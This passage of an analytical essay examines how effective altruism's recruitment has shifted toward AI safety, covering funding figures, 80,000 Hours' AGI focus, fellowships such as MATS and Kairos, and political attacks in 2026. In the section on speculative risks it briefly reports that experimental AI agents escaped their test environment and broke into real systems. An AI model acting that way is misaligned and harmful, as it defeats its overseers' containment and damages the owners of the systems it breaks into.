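| General longtermist community building, including events, media and student outreach (all funders CEARCH counted) | 2021–2023 | $153 million |
| Longtermist talent development (all funders CEARCH counted) | 2021–2023 | $106 million |
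| Technical AI safety (Coefficient Giving) | 2024 | $46 million |
| Technical AI safety (Coefficient Giving) | 2025 | $157 million |
| AI safety university groups, mentorship and related projects at Kairos (Coefficient Giving) | two years from 2026 | $50 million |

CEARCH's totals, which exclude FTX, average $51 million a year for general community building and $35 million for talent. The technical AI safety figures, from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), include a lot of research funding, so the $111 million rise does not measure spending on recruitment. The Kairos grant is a better measure, and its average of $25 million a year is more than CEA's total spending in 2025.

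### 80,000 Hours focuses on AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation and one of EA's largest sources of recruits, announced a change of strategy in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It would put its proactive effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and wanted to influence events before laws and norms were settled. It also said it had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

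80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but expected to publish no new ones unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Its podcast, which had covered many subjects, would cover fewer. Its job board would still list other kinds of work, but with a higher bar for including them. One-to-one advising changed least because it already gave priority to people interested in AI. 80,000 Hours went ahead with a book version of its general career guide. The organization would still cover biosecurity where AI made the danger worse, but it would do less to build the EA community.

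Many people who replied to 80,000 Hours on the EA Forum were unhappy, including some who thought AI deserved more attention. One, who worked on AI full-time, pointed out that existential risk was not most EA members' top cause, and that about 30% of members said they would not have got involved if EA hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. Another wanted a separate organisation for AI careers, so that 80,000 Hours could keep the trust and search ranking it had built over thirteen years of advising on many causes. Staff conceded that the change might shrink their audience, but thought it was worthwhile because careers differ so much in impact. They also hoped that a more urgent message would reach new people, including older ones.

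A more philosophical complaint was that 80,000 Hours had declared the search for the best cause finished. Koehler, who works there, answered that any organisation has to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. That is true, but some are much easier to abandon than others. In an earlier discussion of CEARCH's report, a former donor had argued that a staff member who lost faith in AI safety would leave before 80,000 Hours changed its priorities. Koehler said this was a good question and she wanted to think about it more. The new strategy makes the donor's worry more serious, although 80,000 Hours has promised to look for signs that the strategy is wrong.

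Other causes may lose recruits. In the EA Survey of late 2022, 80,000 Hours had introduced to EA 12.5% of the people who gave global poverty the highest rating, more than any other source except personal contacts, and 9% of those who gave animal welfare the highest rating. 80,000 Hours suggested that other groups, such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good, could fill the gap. Howie replied for CEA that its principles-first approach had not changed. He agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important and said CEA could take over some of the work 80,000 Hours was giving up.

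### MATS, from 5 fellows to 120

MATS began as a side project by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers. Open Philanthropy gave the project its first $250,000 in 2019. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

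Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, and usually meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. The mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, non-profits, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Research managers help fellows who get stuck. Afterwards, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received. The program itself admits only 4–7% of applicants.

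MATS's costs have grown as the program has expanded. Open Philanthropy gave it $3.4 million in June 2024 and another $2.3 million for the research expenses of its winter 2024–25 cohort. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. At those rates, 120 fellows would cost up to $5.2 million, and three such cohorts would cost over $15 million a year, not counting housing, food, travel and staff.

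While recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. It said about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded an organisation or research team. MATS now puts the first figure at 75% for people who took part before 2026. The lower figure could reflect newer alumni still looking for work, a harder job market or a slightly different definition of the field. By either figure, several hundred former fellows work in AI safety or security.

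BlueDot and Kairos work nearer the start of the pipeline, where programmes can take far more people but have less information about what participants do afterwards.

| | MATS | BlueDot Impact | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main activity | Full-time research fellowship | Online courses | University groups and research mentorship |
| Recent scale | 120 fellows in summer 2026 | More than 10,000 people trained in total | Over 100 group organisers a semester and, in its latest mentorship round, an expected 500 or more mentees |
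| Reported job outcomes | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | 25% of graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months | About 80 people found full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations |

BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that the organization has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants, some of them to people changing careers. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve when it announced its $50 million grant later that year (Kairos, 2026).

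### Placements are not the same as effects

The counts of fellows and alumni jobs don't show how many people would have entered AI safety anyway. To estimate this, programmes mostly ask their participants. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents thought it at least possible that they would not have published their work without the programme. That figure includes both people who thought MATS was probably essential and people who merely couldn't rule it out, and only 46% of the alumni who received the survey answered it.

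Kairos found its roughly 80 placements by having an AI agent search for former participants and then checking each case by hand, and it considers the number conservative. It also believes its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of the placements, partly because many of the people had no contact with any other AI safety programme. That estimate is much less certain than the count. BlueDot's 25% is hard to interpret even as a count, because BlueDot hasn't defined an impactful role or said how many graduates the figure covers.

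*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. It argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose a fellowship helps Ana win a research job that would have gone to Ben, who is just as able. The fellowship can count a placement, but the field has gained nothing unless Ana starts sooner or the employer saves time on hiring. MATS's survey gives some reason to worry about the first condition, since 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

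Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. If their scores were almost the same, a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. Researchers could find most outcomes on LinkedIn, though they would have to pool several programmes to get enough people. MATS would be awkward to study this way because its mentors choose fellows through rankings, with no single pass mark. It could still compare fellows with applicants whom mentors nearly chose.

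Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that its main purpose is to get talented people into the field faster, including those who would have arrived eventually. He also pointed to organisations such as the AI evaluator Apollo Research, whose founder says it would not exist without MATS. A few cases like that could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and a study of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Kidd said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had never published the results, so nobody else can check whatever evidence it has.

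### What each kind of recruitment is good for

Speed is the best argument for AI-specific recruitment. If AGI could arrive by 2030, a student who spends two years comparing causes and another two building skills may be too late, though the advantage of speed shrinks if AGI is decades away. Kairos once thought that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. The estimate covers only those participants, perhaps the top tenth in its mentorship programme, and depends on Kairos's own judgement of impact. But even a slower AI-specific route would be quicker than waiting for someone to pass through general EA first.

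AI programmes can also recruit people who would never call themselves effective altruists. Kairos's mentorship programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many of the additional applications were weak, but the number of good ones rose too. Some of these applicants are afraid that AI will kill them and their families, and they don't need a theory about future generations to want to prevent that.

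Part of the case for general community building is that today's priorities may be wrong. A programme that selects and trains people for AI safety gives them skills and friends tied to that field, which makes it harder to leave, and teaches them less about how to decide whether they should. 80,000 Hours itself says that EA's core ideas matter especially for people at AI companies, who can do a lot of accidental harm. A commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that training safety researchers could speed up AI if some of them moved into making models more capable. An organiser who knew Kairos's work replied that it screens for people who care about making AI go well. Good screening would reduce the risk, but Kairos has not published figures on how many participants go on to work on making models more capable.

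General groups also bring people from different causes together. AI programmes have begun to do some of this, since BlueDot, MATS and Kairos all now cover biosecurity, but none of them offers a comparable route into global health or animal welfare. Kairos argued in April 2026 that AI safety lacked generalists, such as people who can run organisations and events, more than it lacked researchers. General groups might help with that shortage, since running an EA group is decent practice for such work.

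These arguments support creating new AI programmes more strongly than converting general ones. If a new programme fails, the rest of the movement loses only some money and staff. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, the movement lost an adviser on many causes, and replacing that adviser would take years.

### New money, and the part FTX played

Most of the money for AI appears to be new. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion, and CEA's spending rose slightly that year. *Historical EA funding data* found that Open Philanthropy's grants for AI had increased, while its funding for other catastrophic risks was roughly level with the previous five years. It concluded that the AI money was either additional or came at the expense of causes outside catastrophic risk. The data don't show which, and the grants database may have been missing up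 to half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. A commenter also found the level funding hard to reconcile with cuts at several well-known organisations working on risks other than AI.

The clearest transfer was at 80,000 Hours, which redirected its existing staff, readers and reputation toward AI. Less visibly, AI grants can crowd out grants to EA groups even when money is plentiful, because grantmakers have to assess both and, according to Coefficient Giving, their time is scarce.

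The AI talent pipeline existed before FTX collapsed. AI Safety Camp, a research program, started in 2018, and BlueDot began as Cambridge reading groups in 2021. BlueDot's first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. Open Philanthropy was funding MATS by April 2022, when FTX still seemed to be a second wealthy donor.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, so comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. The timing of later changes suggests that FTX was not the main cause, because the biggest came well after 2023, when the damage was fresh. In 2025, 80,000 Hours changed its strategy and Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical AI safety grants, and SPAR's applications jumped in 2026. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both explained their decisions by progress in AI, and Kairos found that many applicants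 cited recent AI news. Organisations might prefer not to mention a scandal, so their explanations alone would be weak evidence, but the dates support them.

The FTX collapse more likely made general EA a less attractive alternative. It damaged the movement's reputation and raised the bar for funding, which gave new AI programmes good reason to recruit under their own names. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The collapse also gave some people a reason to resist the shift. The AI worker who objected to 80,000 Hours' decision thought the movement had been right to back away from committing fully to longtermism after the FTX era, and saw the new focus on AI as a step back towards it.

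## Outside criticism of recruiting people into AI safety

People outside the movement criticize this recruitment for nearly opposite reasons. Critics on the left mostly say that rich technologists are paying students to study science fiction, or training staff for AI companies. The Trump administration regards the movement as a political network trying to slow those companies down.

### Students and speculative risks

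The oldest complaint is that donors pay talented students to worry about AI wiping out humanity when AI already harms people in more ordinary ways, such as through biased hiring software. A month after FTX failed, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022). She described EA as an overwhelmingly white and male group that had come to drive the AI research agenda, and she thought the movement was creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. The next year she and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped EA with six other outlooks, including transhumanism and rationalism, under the label TESCREAL. Students still use the term, for example in *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper.

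In July 2023, the Washington Post reported that technology philanthropists were funding student work on AI risk at elite universities such as Stanford, and that one fellowship paid student organisers up to $80,000 a year. Pay at that level can change what students work on even if nobody misleads them.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accused EA of attracting people with charities for the global poor and then steering them towards AI doom, which would be close to deception. This charge has weakened as recruitment has moved out of EA groups, because someone who applies for an AI safety course knows what it is about. It still has some force against general EA groups if their funders judge them by how many members end up working on AI.

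Some later critics no longer treat present and future harms as competing concerns. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said it took both current and long-term risks seriously, but objected to extreme positions about superintelligence, which it thought weakened AI governance.

Events have also made part of the worry less speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into real systems. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire EA, cited this and similar hacks in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) as proof that the movement had been right to warn about AI. These hacks are good evidence that AI agents can do serious things nobody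 asked for, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone.

Critics still complain about the money. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a world that ignores aviation engineers and instead pays new science graduates vast sums to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire is partly about experience, since aviation safety relies on people who have spent years studying accidents, while AI safety fellowships often take people near the start of their careers.

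Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has been involved in EA since at least 2017, describes AI safety as a much less exotic field in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026). Most people she knows in it work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls, and others keep records of AI failures. If her acquaintances are typical, many fellows already work on risks that Greenwood would recognise.

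Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that AI safety fails two of EA's own tests for choosing causes. It says the field is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and not neglected, because Anthropic went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. It therefore concludes that the conferences and fellowships mainly pass money around a self-selecting community.

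The $1.5 trillion is what investors think an AI business is worth, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI safety. The lack of a plan could also be a reason to pay for research. Jacobin is more convincing when it points out that safety methods, such as training models on human feedback, have often also made AI more capable.

None of these critics shows what the recruits would have done otherwise. The complaint about present harms is serious if a fellowship draws someone away from research on biased software, but a recruit who would otherwise have worked at a trading firm is no loss to research on present harms.

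### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays AI policy fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Naked Capitalism's commentary on the story, *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), emphasised that many of the people involved held several roles and belonged to more than one influential group. Its title also accused the network of producing policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The White House said roughly the opposite three years later.

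Congressional offices have small budgets, so a free expert is attractive. The funder can have plenty of influence without telling the fellow what to advise, just by choosing which experts are available for free, especially if it tends to pick people who already worry about the same risks.

Defenders can point out that the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Washington since the 1970s, and few people call that infiltration. But those fellows come from many fields and have many sponsors. A better comparison would be a programme in which one donor pays for much of the expertise on a subject and has strong views about it. Disclosing who pays each fellow would help, though it wouldn't give Congress a wider choice of free experts.

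### The attacks of autumn 2026

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research that makes large models capable, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In his resignation note, quoted in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Leaders of several AI companies then called for slower development. President Trump answered that the danger was a hoax.

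The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, said EA-linked organisations were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules which could hold America back against its competitors. On 16 September, a Pentagon-linked account added that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". These posts were part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes, according to *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

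A memo that circulated in the White House the following week came closest to criticizing recruitment. It claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the memo's author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, although news reports have called it a White House memo. Much of it was about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his family's ties to EA. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

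The administration had a political reason to make EA the issue. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, argued that opponents of regulation were using the culture war to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to laws. This motive doesn't make the funding links false, but it explains why the attacks contained so little about what any fellowship teaches or how it chooses people.

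In October, the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, ran a more detailed article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. In it, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government slowdown of AI. The article focuses on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed a week after the July hacking disclosure.

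| Link that Wang reports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|
| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support | That EA funders asked them to |
| Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 | That Longview had any part in the letter |
| Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, gave to a political committee funded mostly through a group that Anthropic finances | That Anthropic directed him or Guidelight |
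| Anthropic ranks among the top campaign contributors to two congressmen who introduced AI bills on 23 July | That the donations led to the bills |

These links show that many of the people involved share funders and former employers. The letter itself named the two nonprofits, so their help was not secret. Some of the links are also very weak. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley became a director at Longview more than a year after the fund closed. Showing that there was a premeditated plan would require evidence such as messages, meetings or instructions from before the events it supposedly exploited. The article's chain of jobs and donations includes none.

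The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar argument about Coxon's resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He argued that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the companies, and that an EA network helped him stage his exit for maximum publicity. But even Goertzel thinks the fear is sincere, and Coxon left two months before his shares vested, a financial sacrifice that suggests his resignation wasn't a stunt. Friends may well have helped him publicise his decision, but that doesn't mean a network made it for him.

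In *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), the critic Venkatesh Rao describes an "EA formation" of philanthropists, researchers and AI company staff who have learned to reason in the same way. He argues that they are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers. Because the formation exists to change careers, institutions and the flow of money, he thinks it needs checks as its power grows. People with the same training could push policy in one direction without ever speaking to each other, so his argument doesn't require a conspiracy.

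Defenders often answer that EA has no leader. That is a fair reply to Wang but not to Rao, whose argument doesn't require one. Answering Rao would require evidence that people who come through these programmes disagree about AI policy about as much as other experts do, and nobody seems to have collected it.

### Closeness to AI companies

Other critics think the movement is too friendly to the companies that the White House accuses it of obstructing. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is also too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and he wants humanists to lead the opposition instead. His article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic went public.

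Torres had warned about the share sale two months earlier in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicting that the sale would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres distrusts how the movement would spend it, citing the Oxfordshire manor house that CEA's parent bought for $18.5 million and the idea that lavish spending was worthwhile if it recruited another Bankman-Fried.

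Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term, and her brother Dario has said that he isn't an effective altruist, though he is sympathetic to much of effective altruism. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant*, finds this hard to believe because Dario Amodei's involvement with the EA charity evaluator GiveWell goes back to 2008. Anthropic has ties to EA all the same. It encourages new employees to commit some of their shares to charity, and some employees have reportedly suggested that their donations will go to EA-linked organisations. Other ties include MATS's mentors from AI companies and Robinson's seat on Anthropic's trust when CEA hired him.

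Donations in shares create a conflict of interest even if everyone is sincere. Suppose an Anthropic employee plans to give $10 million of stock to a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety. If the nonprofit campaigned successfully for a law slowing AI development, and the law cut the share price by 30%, the gift would be worth $3 million less. That conflict ends once the donor sells the shares and gives the cash instead. Donors who still work at the company or hold more of its stock might still create a conflict.

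EA could both help AI companies and push to restrict them, though it is hard to believe that it is at once their loyal supplier and a plot to cripple them. Some recruits join Anthropic and make its models better, while others go to Washington and argue for limits on what it can build. The same donors could pay for both, and a company might welcome rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. One test of which influence is stronger would be whether groups funded by Anthropic's employees support laws that Anthropic opposes.

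### Whether EA is AI safety

Robinson has publicly answered this criticism by telling AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety" and that global health has received much more money than AI for many years, according to eNCA.

The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, no longer fits that description, so Robinson's claim is misleading about where its money goes now. Of the roughly $840 million in 2025 grants that Jacobin counted, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. The count is incomplete, because Coefficient Giving says it gave over $1 billion that year. But if the total was about $1 billion and all the missing money went to global health, global health would still have received only about $310 million. Robinson could be right about the whole movement over many years,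 since other donors, especially those who follow GiveWell, give heavily to global health.

A movement could give most of its money to global health and still spend most of its recruitment budget on AI, so the share of money going to global health doesn't answer critics of recruitment. A million dollars spent on malaria nets may save many lives but recruits hardly any students, while the same sum would cover stipends and computing for about 23 MATS fellows.

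Olvera defends the movement differently. She thinks the public judges EA by its loudest minority, the people who believe AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. MacAskill was disappointed by that group's best-known book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She also says AI safety is becoming a separate movement with its own recruitment pipelines, and that many newcomers join out of concern about AI rather than through EA. Her evidence about people's opinions comes mostly from her own circles, but the growth of AI-specific programmes supports her claim about recruitment.

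People inside EA have noticed the same separation but are less pleased about it. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, adapted from a memo for a meeting of movement leaders, argues that EA should adopt the mission of making the transition to advanced AI go well, and take on neglected problems such as AI welfare and concentration of power. So EA isn't the same as AI safety, but some EA thinkers want it to focus much more on AI than it already does.

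### Interest after the attacks

The attacks brought EA publicity. *The Economist* put it on its cover in October as "this century's biggest idea". In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked it from the left as a justification for Silicon Valley's hoarding of wealth. Since hardly any Americans had a view of EA in early 2023, many people probably first heard of it from its critics.

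It is less clear whether they liked what they heard. Robinson says people have been curious about EA since the summer, but some attendees of the October conference he cited had probably decided to go before the attacks began. Singer cites a poll in *The Economist* that found majority support among people familiar with EA's ideas, but those people were probably more sympathetic to begin with, and a single poll can't show whether support rose or fell.

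Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration's campaign started, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But people can fear AI without being interested in EA, and the summer's hacks could have frightened them regardless of what the Pentagon did. Monthly newsletter sign-ups and course applications from before and after mid-September would be much better evidence of the campaign's effect on recruitment. AI safety programmes would need to publish their figures separately, because a student put off by the attacks on EA might still apply for a fellowship that doesn't mention it.
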